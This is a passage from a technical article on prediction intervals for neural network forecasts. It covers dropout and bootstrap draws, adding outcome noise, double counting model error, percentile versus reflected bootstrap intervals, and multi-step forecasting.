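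Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, reduced the bootstrap to a single training run. Their method, NeuBoots, divides the observations into $S$ blocks, where $S$ is the number of units that feed the last layer. At every epoch it draws a new set of positive random weights, $\alpha\sim S\times\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1)$, and uses them twice. They multiply the values of the $S$ units, and they also weight the blocks in the loss:

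$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_{u(i)}\;\ell\Big(M\big(F(x_i)\odot\alpha\big),\,y_i\Big).$$

Here $F$ is the network up to its last layer, $M$ is the last layer, $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication, $u(i)$ is the block of observation $i$, and $\ell$ is the error on one example. The network learns which forecast goes with which weighting of the data, so the forecaster gets a new draw by supplying a new $\alpha$. Dropout also multiplies units by random numbers, but those numbers are unrelated to the observations' weights in the loss.

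Only the last layer has to run again for each draw. In a test on images, Shin and colleagues produced 100 sets of predictions in 1.9 seconds, while dropout took 112 seconds. On a simulated curve, their 95% confidence bands contained the true value nearly 95% of the time, about as often as bands from 1,000 separately trained networks. Dropout's bands sometimes contained it less than 70% of the time.

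Madrid Padilla and colleagues found lower coverage for NeuBoots, between 78% and 89% for nominal 90% intervals. In most of their settings, its coverage was within a few percentage points of the pairs bootstrap's, so NeuBoots seems to imitate refitting fairly well, including refitting's undercoverage. But it trains only one network, so its draws can't reflect how much the forecast would change with different starting weights.

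## Whether the draws contain the noise in the outcome

Each draw is a network output, whether it comes from switching off some units, drawing the weights at random or refitting the network. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs an estimate of the mean outcome for the given input, so the percentiles of the draws bound the fitted mean. A new outcome also contains noise around its mean, which none of these draws includes.

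### How much coverage is lost

Suppose the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the draws have a standard deviation of 0.3, which matches that of the model's error. The percentile interval then extends $1.96\times0.3=0.59$ either side of its centre. Noise and model error together give the outcome a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+0.09}=1.04$ around that centre. Each limit is only 0.56 standard deviations away, so the nominal 95% interval covers about 43% of outcomes. The correct half-width is 2.05, about three and a half times as large.

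For normal errors with noise standard deviation $\sigma$ and model spread $s$, the coverage is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Coverage falls as $s$ falls, so collecting more data makes these intervals worse. In the earlier example of a mean estimated from outcomes with a standard deviation of 20, the 95% percentile interval of the bootstrap draws covers 15% of new outcomes with 100 observations and less than 2% with 10,000. Both are perfectly good confidence intervals for the mean.

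The bootstrap also has this problem, even though its networks learn from noisy outcomes. The noise moves the fitted function, but training averages it over many observations, so only a small part of it reaches the forecast.

A forecaster could raise the dropout rate until the raw percentiles of the draws covered 95% of held-out outcomes, but the spread of the draws would still not vary with the noise from one input to the next.

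Some of the confusion comes from the Bayesian term "posterior predictive distribution", which means the distribution of a new outcome given the training data. Sampling from it requires drawing a set of weights, then drawing an outcome from the noise distribution around that network's output. A dropout pass performs only the first step. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* nevertheless describes dropout passes as samples from the posterior predictive distribution, and in the next sentence treats their variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the passes were such samples, their variance would also include the noise.

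### Intervals published without the noise

Hong and Baker (2025), in *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting*, forecast weekly hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus in 34 US states. For each week they ran their network 50 times with dropout on, at rates of 0.2 and 0.3 in different layers. They called the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 50 outputs a 95% prediction interval. They correctly described the method as estimating epistemic uncertainty, but the range isn't a prediction interval, because no step adds the random variation in admissions from week to week.

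Hong and Baker scored the point forecasts with three measures of accuracy but reported no coverage figure for the intervals. Their only comment on the intervals' performance was that they had observed "empirically reasonable calibration" across climates and seasons. They suggested interval scores as a possible addition. The published results don't show whether the intervals cover 95% of outcomes or far fewer. Dropout at these rates can produce a wide spread for reasons unrelated to the noise, so good coverage is possible but would be a coincidence.

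For counts, the expected number gives a rough check on the interval's width. If admissions are independent events and the expected number in a week is 100, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of 10. A 95% interval much narrower than 80 to 120 is therefore too narrow, even if the model has the expected number exactly right.

Such intervals have had poor coverage where researchers have measured it. Toure and colleagues built nominal 90% intervals from model uncertainty alone, and the dropout intervals covered 33% of outcomes. If the errors were normal, the spread of the draws was about a quarter of the total spread, close to the worked example above. Their dropout result given earlier was better because it included an estimate of the noise. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of 100 dropout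 passes as a baseline and also reports coverage far from 90%.

### A constant noise variance from held-out errors

The simplest remedy is to estimate the noise variance once and add it to the variance of the draws at every input. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, did this for the daily number of completed trips in eight large US and Canadian cities. In their model, an encoder summarised the previous 28 days, and a prediction network turned that summary into a forecast for the next day. They trained it on three years of data, held out the next four months for validation and tested it on the final eight.

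With dropout off, they forecast the $V$ validation outcomes $y'_v$ and averaged the squared errors:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^V\big(y'_v-\hat f(x'_v)\big)^2 .$$

Zhu and Laptev's 95% interval is the point forecast plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\hat\sigma^2}$, where $\eta_1^2$ is the variance of the dropout draws and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the noise variance estimated from held-out errors. They used held-out errors instead of Gal and Ghahramani's formula for the noise because that formula depends on a prior assumption about how smooth the function is, and different assumptions can give very different widths.

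| Included in the 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest city (Chicago) | Highest city (Boston) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Dropout in both, plus the noise variance | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

The noise variance brought average coverage up to the nominal level, but it added only the last 4.6 points. Dropout in the encoder had already added 12.4. Zhu and Laptev attributed the encoder's gain to randomising it, which they said captures uncertainty about days unlike those in the training data. That may be right, but extra spread from any source raises coverage when intervals are too narrow, so some of the gain may have come from compensating for the missing noise.

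Zhu and Laptev didn't report an interval from the noise variance alone, which would have helped to separate these explanations. They estimated that variance from held-out errors, which include the model's error as well as the noise. If the test period had been like the validation period, with normal errors, the noise variance alone would have given about 95% coverage, and adding the dropout variance would have raised it further. Average coverage was 95.2%, so the test months were probably harder to forecast, or large errors were more common than under a normal distribution.

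Coverage also varies between cities around this average. The reported percentages imply 263 test days per city, so the standard error of each city's coverage is about 1.3 points if the days are independent. Coverage is more than three standard errors below 95% in Chicago and more than three above it in Boston. Such differences would be expected if a single noise variance were used for cities with different amounts of noise.

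### A second output for the variance

A network can also learn how the noise changes with the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave their network two outputs, a forecast $\hat y$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$. For normal noise, the loss on one example is

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma^2 .$$

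The network learns $\hat\sigma^2$ by minimizing the loss, without labels for how noisy each example is. Raising $\hat\sigma^2$ shrinks the first term of the loss but increases the second. If the squared error at some input averages $r^2$, the loss there is smallest at $\hat\sigma^2=r^2$. In practice the network outputs $\log\hat\sigma^2$, which can take any real value, so the variance is always positive and training never divides by zero.

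With dropout on, each pass returns a different pair $(\hat y_t,\hat\sigma_t^2)$. As in a deep ensemble, the total variance is the variance of the forecasts $\hat y_t$ plus the average noise variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$.

Kendall and Gal tested how the model variance and the noise variance respond to more training data and to unfamiliar inputs, on the task of estimating how far each point in a photograph is from the camera. When they increased the training set from a quarter of the images to all of them, the average model variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while the noise variance fell only from 0.51 to 0.49. When they tested the network trained on all the images on indoor photographs from a different collection, the model variance rose to 4.87 and the noise variance was 0.46, so the noise variance did not indicate that the inputs were unfamiliar. A forecaster who relied on it alone would leave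 out uncertainty about the model, which is the opposite of Hong and Baker's problem.

Serpell, Araya and colleagues (2020) started with networks that output a mean and a variance, which were already popular for forecasting but did not account for model uncertainty. They added dropout sampling to capture it and tested the combination on seven energy series. Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai (2024), in *Time-Series Interval Forecasting with Dual-Output Monte Carlo Dropout*, used the same design to forecast Thailand's durian exports. They chose the network's settings by the accuracy of its point forecasts on validation data. This criterion does not assess the variance output, so two sets of settings that gave identical point forecasts but very different interval widths would score the same.

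Dividing by $\hat\sigma^2$ in the loss also gives noisy examples less influence on the forecast, which Kendall and Gal welcomed because it limits the damage from wrong labels. But a network that fits some region badly can also reduce its loss by raising the predicted variance there, and the badly fitted examples then do less to correct the forecast. An example with $\hat\sigma=3$ has a ninth of the influence of one with $\hat\sigma=1$ and the same error. Toure and colleagues used a modified loss, β-NLL, that multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance. At their setting of $\beta=0.5$, the example with $\hat\sigma=3$ has a third of the influence.

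### Sampling an outcome for each draw

Adding the noise variance to the variance of the draws gives the right total variance, but a forecaster who then multiplies the standard deviation by 1.96 assumes that the forecast distribution is normal. Adding sampled noise to each draw avoids this assumption, and the percentiles of the draws can then be used as the ends of the interval.

1. Make one random network, by drawing a dropout mask or a set of variational weights, or by refitting on a resample.
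2. Run the input through it to get a mean $\mu_t$ and a noise standard deviation $\sigma_t$.
3. Draw an outcome from the noise distribution they define. For normal noise, $y_t=\mu_t+\sigma_t\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a standard normal number.
4. Repeat, and take the percentiles of the $y_t$.

The $y_t$ are possible outcomes, unlike the $\mu_t$. Drawing them is the second step of sampling from the posterior predictive distribution, so their quality depends on that of the weight draws and the noise distribution. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues drew outcomes this way in the lensing experiment.

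Taking percentiles of sampled outcomes can give a meaningfully different interval from adding variances when the noise level varies between draws. Suppose all the draws give the same mean, but half have a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and half 1.5. The average variance is 1.25, so the 95% normal-approximation interval extends 2.19 either side of the mean. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the sampled outcomes are 2.47 from the mean, because nearly all extreme outcomes come from the noisier half. If the mixture is correct, the normal interval covers 93% of outcomes instead of 95%.

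Sampling also works when the noise isn't normal. For hospital admissions, the network could output the parameters of a distribution over whole numbers, so no limit would fall below zero. Exports can't be zero or negative, but Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai had to count how often their intervals had a lower limit of zero or less.

Sampling noise takes almost no computation, so a forecaster can draw several noise samples for each network. This is most useful for the bootstrap. Fifty refits with 20 noise samples each give 1,000 possible outcomes. When noise accounts for most of the spread in these outcomes, their percentiles are nearly as steady as those from 1,000 refits.

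### Adding a past error to each draw

Past forecast errors can supply the noise if the forecaster doesn't want to choose a noise distribution. *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues, 2022) describes a percentile bootstrap of this kind, one of 20 interval algorithms compared on 11 datasets. The paper notes that the percentiles of the refitted models' predictions alone give only a confidence interval.

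1. Draw a resample of the input-outcome pairs and train a network $\hat f_b$ on it.
2. Use $\hat f_b$ to forecast the observations that the resample left out. Subtract each forecast from its outcome to get the out-of-bag errors.
3. Choose one of these errors at random and call it $e_b$.
4. Add it to the same network's forecast for the new input, $\hat g_b(x)=\hat f_b(x)+e_b$.
5. Repeat $B$ times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the $\hat g_b(x)$ as limits.

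Contarino and colleagues advised using more than 1,000 resamples to estimate tail percentiles accurately. Computing the residuals on left-out observations avoids residuals that overfitting has made too small. The added errors also keep the shape of their original distribution, so if large positive errors are more common than large negative ones, the interval will be lopsided in the same way.

However, the chosen error can come from any input. The prediction for a quiet day is as likely to be given an error from a noisy day as one from another quiet day, so the noise part of the interval is the same for every input, as in Zhu and Laptev's method.

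### Counting the model's error twice

An out-of-bag error isn't pure noise. Writing $f$ for the true mean outcome and $\varepsilon_i$ for the noise in observation $i$, it is

$$y_i-\hat f_b(x_i)=\varepsilon_i+\big(f(x_i)-\hat f_b(x_i)\big),$$

so it includes the network's own error at $x_i$. The forecasts $\hat f_b(x)$ already vary from refit to refit because of model uncertainty. Adding the two gives a variance of about $\sigma^2+2s^2$, when the correct variance is $\sigma^2+s^2$.

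With a noise standard deviation of 1 and a model spread of 0.6, the variance is 1.72 instead of 1.36. The nominal 95% interval extends 2.57 either side of its centre instead of 2.29, and covers about 97% of outcomes. The table compares this mistake with leaving out the noise, for the same noise standard deviation.

| Model spread | Coverage without the noise | Coverage with model error counted twice | Excess width from counting twice |
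|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 95.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 95.9% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 97.2% | 12% |
| 1 | 83% | 98.4% | 22% |
| 2 | 92% | 99.1% | 34% |

Leaving out the noise does the most harm when the model is well determined. Double counting hardly matters in that case, and it is worth correcting only if model uncertainty is comparable to the noise or larger.

The factor of two is approximate and may be too low or too high. Resampling makes each network less accurate, so its out-of-bag errors contain extra model error. If resampling doubles the variance of a network's error, as it does for a simple average, the variance of the draws becomes $\sigma^2+3s^2$, and coverage in the example with a spread of 0.6 is 98.5%.

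There is also an opposite effect, because the same network supplies both the forecast and the error in step 4. If the network forecasts too high by the same amount at every input, the excess in $\hat f_b(x)$ cancels against the excess in $\hat f_b(x_i)$. If it estimates only a single mean, the two forecasts are identical, so $\hat g_b(x)$ is just the past outcome $y_i$ and model error has no effect on it. Flexible networks make mostly unrelated errors at distant inputs, so little of the error cancels.

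Contarino and colleagues also described a normal-approximation version, which adds the variance of the refits to the average squared out-of-bag error. It counts model error twice for the same reason, and they noted that intervals of this type tend to be wider than necessary. Zhu and Laptev acknowledged the same problem in their own method, showing that the held-out error variance exceeds the noise variance by the variance of the fitted model. This excess disappears only as the training set grows without limit.

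A variance output can have the same fault. During dropout training, the error in Kendall and Gal's loss comes from a randomly masked network, so its average square includes the variance of the dropout draws. The learned $\hat\sigma^2$ therefore contains this variance, and adding the variance of the draws to get the total counts it twice. But the errors come from training data, and overfitting makes them too small. In a least-squares linear model, these effects cancel exactly if the draws have the right spread. With 100 observations, ten coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the squared training errors average 0.9 and the variance of the fit averages 0.1, which add up to 1. Dropout has no such guarantee, and its spread may be much too large. Kendall and Gal observed that when they modelled only one kind of uncertainty, it partly made up for the absence of the other.

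### Avoiding the double count

Leaving the refits out of the interval and adding held-out errors to a single point forecast avoids counting model error twice. The R package *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) does this by default, with 1,000 resampled errors. In their example, a random forest predicted turnout by county in the 2016 US presidential election, and the nominal 90% intervals covered 90.7% of the test counties. Average coverage over repeated splits of the data was slightly below 90%.

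In *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting*, Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues (2025) also added past errors to forecasts of 1,360 monthly series from health sites in Côte d'Ivoire. They simulated 1,000 future paths for each series, assuming that future errors will resemble past ones. Held-out errors are safer here too than errors from the months used to fit the model.

Officials told Hewage and colleagues that they cared most about the upper limit, because they wanted to avoid running out of stock. In the example with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a model spread of 0.3, a clinic that set its stock at the 97.5th percentile of the raw network outputs would run out in 29% of months instead of 2.5%.

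Adding errors to a single forecast gives an interval of the same width at every input. The interval doesn't widen where training data are sparse, although that widening is the main reason for making draws. Randahl and colleagues partly remedy this by choosing errors from similar cases more often, but this requires enough similar cases, and unusual inputs have few by definition.

The forecaster can keep the draws and estimate the noise variance by subtracting their average variance from the average squared held-out error. In the example with a spread of 0.6, this gives $1.36-0.36=1$. Adding the variance of the draws back at each new input then counts model error once, and the interval still widens where the draws disagree. The noise estimate depends on the draws having the right spread. If dropout makes the spread too large, the estimate is too small, and a negative estimate means that the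 average variance of the draws exceeds the average squared error.

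## Which percentiles to read: quantile and reverse percentile intervals

The forecaster needs a rule for turning the draws into interval limits. Two simple rules for bootstrap draws use the same pair of percentiles but can give quite different intervals. Statisticians developed both for confidence intervals, so the arguments for them concern estimates of a fixed quantity and need some changes before they apply to forecasts.

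### Two formulas and several names

Let $m$ be the estimate from the original data, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lower and upper percentiles of the bootstrap estimates. The two intervals are

$$\text{percentile: }[a,\;b]\qquad\qquad\text{reverse percentile: }[2m-b,\;2m-a].$$

With $m=100$, $a=90$ and $b=130$, the percentile interval is 90 to 130 and the reverse interval is 70 to 110. Both are 40 wide, but the reverse interval extends as far below the estimate as the percentile interval extends above it. The two intervals are the same only if $a$ and $b$ are equally far from $m$.

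Some writers use "quantile bootstrap" and "reverse percentile bootstrap" as synonyms, although the formulas differ. "Quantile" usually means the plain percentiles, as in the quantile prediction intervals of *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (Wu and Politis, 2023). "Percentile" is ambiguous too. According to Chernick's *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing*, the statistician Peter Hall used "percentile method" for the reverse, or reflected, version and called Efron's version the "other" or "backwards" one. The Python library SciPy offers both and labels the reflected one "basic" or "reverse".

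### Hall's argument for reflecting

Write $\theta$ for the true value and $m^*$ for an estimate from a resample, so that $m^*-m$ stands in for the estimation error $m-\theta$. In the example, the resampled estimates run from 10 below $m$ to 30 above it. If real errors behave the same way, $m$ itself is probably between 10 below and 30 above the true value. The true value is then between 30 below and 10 above $m$, or 70 to 110. For a 95% interval,

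$$0.95=P(a-m<m^*-m<b-m)\approx P(a-m<m-\theta<b-m)=P(2m-b<\theta<2m-a).$$

The percentile interval has its longer side in the opposite direction. Hesterberg (2014) recounts in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that Hall called this interval "the wrong pivot, backwards". A pivot is a quantity whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown true value.

Reflection works well when an estimator has a constant bias. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a normally distributed estimate is too high by 0.2 standard errors on average. Resampling adds another 0.2, so the centre of the percentile interval is 0.4 standard errors too high on average. A nominal 90% percentile interval then covers the true value 87% of the time, lies entirely above it 11% of the time and lies entirely below it 2% of the time. Reflection subtracts the bias instead of adding it again, which restores the coverage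 to 90%.

Neural networks can have such a bias when they smooth over a peak. If the original network predicts 90 at a true peak of 100, and refits on resampled residuals predict 86, then the percentile interval is centred near 86 and the reverse percentile interval near 94.

However, Hall's argument assumes that refitting the original data would give $m$ again, which training noise prevents. If the random start pushed the original forecast up by 4, the average of many refits would not include that push, and the reverse interval would be centred 8 too high. In the earlier example, the data contribute a standard deviation of 3 and training contributes 4. With normal errors and no bias, a nominal 95% reverse interval for the true mean would cover only 75%, while the percentile interval would cover 99.9%. A forecaster who wants to reflect the percentile interval should therefore reflect it about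 the average of many networks trained on the original data, which Ben Arie and Gorfine already used to calculate their widths.

### Efron's argument for plain percentiles

Estimates often have natural limits, which the reverse interval can cross. R-bloggers' *Understanding Bootstrap Confidence Interval Output from the R boot Package* works through the correlation between law-school admission scores and grades, estimated at 0.776. With 500 resamples, the 95% percentile interval was 0.46 to 0.96, and the reverse interval was 0.59 to 1.09. No resampled correlation can exceed 1, so the percentiles can't either, but reflecting them around the estimate can give values above 1. Similarly, if a sales estimate is 10 and the upper percentile is 25, the reverse interval starts at −5.

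The percentile interval also stays the same when the forecaster changes the scale. Many forecasters train networks on the logarithm of sales and convert back. In the example with $m=100$, the percentile interval is still 90 to 130, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the draws. The reverse interval was 70 to 110, but it becomes $m^2/b$ to $m^2/a$, or 77 to 111.

Efron's justification for the percentile interval builds on this property. Suppose some increasing function $g$ makes the transformed estimate $g(m)$ normally distributed around $g(\theta)$ with a constant spread. On that scale the draws are symmetric, so both intervals agree and both are right. Converting the limits back preserves the percentiles, so the percentile interval is also right on the original scale and can be computed without knowing $g$.

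The percentile interval works well in a small example from Breheny's *Bootstrap confidence intervals*. The data are ten draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, and the quantity of interest is $e^\mu$. The exact interval was 0.49 to 2.29, the percentile interval was 0.50 to 2.10, and the normal approximation gave 0.15 to 1.81. The estimate must have been about 1.06, the midpoint of the exact interval on the log scale, so the reverse percentile interval would have been roughly 0.02 to 1.62.

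### Where the asymmetry comes from

Hall's argument assumes that estimation errors have the same distribution whatever the true value is. Hesterberg objected that this fails for skewed data. If a sample contains too few of the rare large observations, both its mean and its spread are too small. The interval must then extend many of these too-small standard errors upwards to contain the true mean, but reflection shortens the interval on that side.

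Different causes can produce draws that look the same. The table gives 90% limits for three of Hesterberg's cases, measured in standard errors from the estimate.

| Cause of the asymmetry | Percentile | Reverse percentile | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate biased upwards by 0.2 | −1.44 to +1.84 | −1.84 to +1.44 | −1.84 to +1.44 |
| Exponential of a normal estimate | −1.43 to +1.84 | −1.84 to +1.43 | −1.43 to +1.84 |
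| Mean of skewed data | −1.43 to +1.81 | −1.81 to +1.43 | −1.13 to +2.75 |

The percentile limits are practically identical in all three rows, but the correct limits differ, so a forecaster who sees only a lopsided set of draws can't tell which rule to use. Hesterberg considered the percentile interval a reasonable compromise when nothing more is known, and advised against the reverse interval in practice.

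Simulations with exponential data support this advice. Hesterberg found that a 95% percentile interval for the mean needed about 2,400 observations before each end missed between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time, while the reverse interval needed more than 8,000. Falk and Kaufmann (1991), in *Coverage Probabilities of Bootstrap-Confidence Intervals for Quantiles*, also favoured the percentile interval (their "backward" version) when the estimate is itself a sample quantile. They proved that it has the same length as the reverse interval and higher coverage.

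These results are for means and quantiles. Reflection may still be better for a biased neural network, provided the forecaster has dealt with the training noise.

### Corrected percentiles and studentised errors

Hall (1988) compared seven bootstrap methods in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* and chose neither simple rule. The two most promising methods were a percentile interval with corrected levels and a reflected interval with rescaled errors.

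The corrected version is Efron's BCa interval, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It takes its limits from the draws, as the percentile interval does, but changes which percentiles to read. For a limit at level $\alpha$, DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, gave the level to read as

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z_\alpha}{1-A\,(z_0+z_\alpha)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\alpha$ is its $\alpha$ percentile. The bias correction $z_0$ is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the share of draws below the original estimate, so it is zero when that share is one half. The acceleration $A$ measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. If both are zero, the result is the ordinary percentile interval.

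For the law-school correlation, Chernick reports that 43.1% of the resampled correlations fell below the estimate under a normal model, which makes $z_0=-0.17$. With $A=0$, a 90% interval uses the 2.3rd and 90.3rd percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th, and runs from 0.488 to 0.900. The exact interval is 0.496 to 0.898, and the uncorrected percentiles give 0.536 to 0.911.

The correction can push a limit far into the tail. In an example from DiCiccio and Efron, a 90% interval uses the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles. They recommended about 2,000 resamples, and only ten of those would lie beyond the 99.5th percentile. Refitting a neural network that many times is rarely practical. Chernick also noted that $A$ is hard to determine.

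The studentised bootstrap, also called bootstrap-t or percentile-t, keeps Hall's reflection but divides each error by its own standard error:

$$t^*=\frac{m^*-m}{s^*},\qquad \text{interval: }\big[m-q_{0.975}\,s,\;\; m-q_{0.025}\,s\big].$$

Here $s$ and $s^*$ are the standard errors of $m$ and $m^*$, and $q$ denotes the percentiles of $t^*$. A refit with an unusually large error often has an unusually large standard error too, so their ratio varies less with the true value than the raw error does. In Hesterberg's simulation, this interval needed about 100 observations to reach the accuracy that the percentile interval reached with 2,400. Hall (1989) proved in *Unusual Properties of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals in Regression Problems* that, for the slope of a regression line, this interval's two-sided coverage error shrinks as $1/n^2$, compared with the usual $1/n$ in other problems.

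Computing $s^*$ is difficult for neural networks. Without a formula for it, every refit needs its own second round of resampling. A thousand refits with 50 further refits each would take 51,000 training runs, or nearly six years on one processor at an hour per run.

### From estimates to forecasts

A prediction interval must also allow for the noise in a new outcome $y$, which the estimation arguments leave out. With $m$ now the network's forecast, $f$ the true mean and $\varepsilon$ the noise, the forecast error is

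$$y-m=\varepsilon+(f-m).$$

The bootstrap says that $m-f$ behaves like $m^*-m$, so $f-m$ behaves like $m-m^*$. A resampled noise term $e^*$ replaces $\varepsilon$. A draw of the outcome is therefore

$$y^*=m+(m-m^*)+e^*=2m-m^*+e^*,$$

and the limits are the ordinary percentiles of these draws. If the forecast is 100, the refit gives 104 and the noise term is −12, the draw is 84. The percentile version, $m^*+e^*$, would give 92.

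Hall's argument reverses only the estimation error. The noise already has the right sign because it is the deviation of an outcome from its mean. Reflecting the interval after adding noise to the draws wrongly reverses the noise as well.

Suppose the forecast is 100, there is no estimation error, and the noise follows an exponential distribution with mean 20, shifted down by 20 so that its mean is zero. Outcomes can't fall below 80, but they can be far above 100. The correct 90% interval goes from the 5th percentile, $80-20\log 0.95=81$, to the 95th, $80-20\log 0.05=140$. The table compares four ways of treating the same draws. The score is the average interval score, where lower is better.

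| Rule applied to the noisy draws | Interval | Coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentiles | 81 to 140 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 79 |
| Normal approximation | 67 to 133 | 93% | 0% | 7% | 94 |
| Bias-corrected percentiles | 84 to 172 | 82% | 17% | 1% | 98 |
| Everything reflected | 60 to 119 | 86% | 0% | 14% | 116 |

Reflecting everything gives an interval that has the right width but is too low. A third of it lies below 80, where no outcome can occur, and all the outcomes it misses are above its upper limit. A shop that set its stock at that limit would run out 14% of the time instead of 5%.

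Anyone who passes noisy draws to standard software can make the error shown in the bias-corrected row, because the software may use BCa by default, as SciPy does. Because the noise is skewed, 63% of these draws lie below the forecast. The formula treats that imbalance as bias in the estimate and moves both limits up. (The row sets $A$ to zero.) All these corrections are meant only for the estimation part.

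When noise dominates, reflecting a skewed estimation error barely changes the interval. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 20, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 4 and is as skewed as an exponential distribution. Reflecting the estimation error then moves each limit of a 90% interval by less than 0.2, on an interval 67 wide. Reflection matters more when the average of the refits differs from the original forecast. If that average is 4 higher, the intervals with and without reflection are centred 8 apart.

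In *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression*, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero (2025) tested both versions on linear models that forecast a series from its own past values. Their percentile method uses $m^*+e^*$. Their other method resamples the "predictive root" (the outcome minus its forecast), which gives $2m-m^*+e^*$ for one step ahead. They simulated 500 series of only 25 observations with right-skewed noise, and checked each nominal 95% interval against 1,000 possible next values.

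| Method | Coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 92.8% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 11.8 |
| Percentile | 94.1% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 13.2 |
| Predictive root | 94.5% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 13.9 |

The two bootstrap versions differ by 0.4 points, even with so few observations. Part of that difference may come from the predictive-root method's use of leave-one-out residuals, which tend to be larger, rather than from the reflection. Both versions balanced the misses much better than the normal formula did. Lam and Veall, in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts*, found that the normal formula gets worse as the sample grows when the noise isn't normal. This is probably because more data shrinks the estimation error, which is close to normal, but leaves the non-normal noise unchanged.

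Novo and Sánchez-Sellero gave a theoretical reason to prefer the predictive root. An interval is valid if its coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. Estimation error vanishes in that limit, so a method can be valid even if it gets the estimation part wrong. They proved that the predictive root has a stronger property, pertinence, which requires the estimation part and the noise part to each have approximately the right distribution and to be independent.

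### Dropout and variational draws

The reason for reflecting bootstrap draws doesn't apply to posterior draws. A bootstrap draw shows what the estimate might have been with other data, so the forecaster has to work backwards from it to the truth. A posterior draw $f_t$ is already a possible value of the true mean given the observed data. If 95% of the posterior for mean sales lies between 90 and 130, then the probability that mean sales are in that range is 95%, wherever the point forecast is. Reflecting that range around a point forecast of 100 would give 70 to 110, which leaves out values that are plausible under the posterior and adds others that are very unlikely. A draw of the outcome is $f_t+\varepsilon_t$, also without reflection.

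People who use dropout or variational weights read plain percentiles because both methods are meant to approximate a posterior. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) defines the dropout prediction interval as two percentiles of the predictions from the passes. It calls such intervals "assumption-free", but warns that they are sensitive to the dropout rate, the architecture and the number of passes. Reading percentiles avoids assuming a shape for the draws, but the interval still depends on the assumptions used to produce them.

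Percentiles are also convenient because their limits can be converted between scales. Hong and Baker calculated theirs on rescaled admissions and then converted the limits back. After any increasing conversion, including a logarithm, the converted limits are the same percentiles of the converted draws.

The Bayesian justification is weaker for dropout, since Le Folgoc and colleagues dispute that its draws come from anything like a posterior. But rejecting that justification doesn't make reflection correct, because random masks don't imitate collecting new data. It is also unclear which point to reflect about, because in a nonlinear network the forecast with dropout off generally differs from the average of the dropout passes. If the forecast is 100 and the average is 97, a roughly symmetric percentile interval is centred near 97, and reflecting it about 100 would move the centre to about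 103. The gap of 3 comes from how the network responds to missing units, so it is no reason to think that the true mean is above 100.

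## Forecasts several steps ahead

Someone planning next year's production needs a forecast for each of the next twelve months. The most useful input for each forecast is usually the previous month's value, but for every month after the first, that value isn't known yet.

### Recursive and direct forecasting

A recursive forecaster uses one network, trained to predict the next value from the last few. The January forecast becomes an input to the February forecast, and so on. A direct forecaster has a separate trained output for each horizon (the number of steps ahead), and every output uses only data available today.

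Direct forecasts don't use the network's own earlier forecasts, so a bad one doesn't affect later ones. Politis and Wu (2023) described two drawbacks of this approach in *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*. A model that forecasts twelve months ahead doesn't use the eleven values in between, even in the training data, where they are available. Its errors are also dependent, because forecasts made in successive months miss many of the same shocks.

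Recursive forecasting goes wrong in a nonlinear model if the forecaster feeds back only the point forecast. Suppose each day's value is the absolute value of the previous day's value, plus noise with mean 0, and tomorrow's value is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Tomorrow's mean is 0, and feeding back 0 gives a forecast of 0 for the day after, but the correct forecast is 1.

Wu and Politis measured this effect on simulated series of 400 observations from a logarithmic model. Five steps ahead, the mean squared error was 1.61 when they fed back the point forecast and 1.22 when they averaged 1,000 simulated futures. One step ahead, it was 0.96 with both methods.

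### Simulating a path

A simulated future, or path, is a draw that covers all the dates at once.

1. Choose one network, by drawing a dropout mask or a set of variational weights, or by refitting on a resample.
2. Run the latest observed values through it to get a mean for the next date.
3. Add a random noise term, from a fitted distribution or from past errors.
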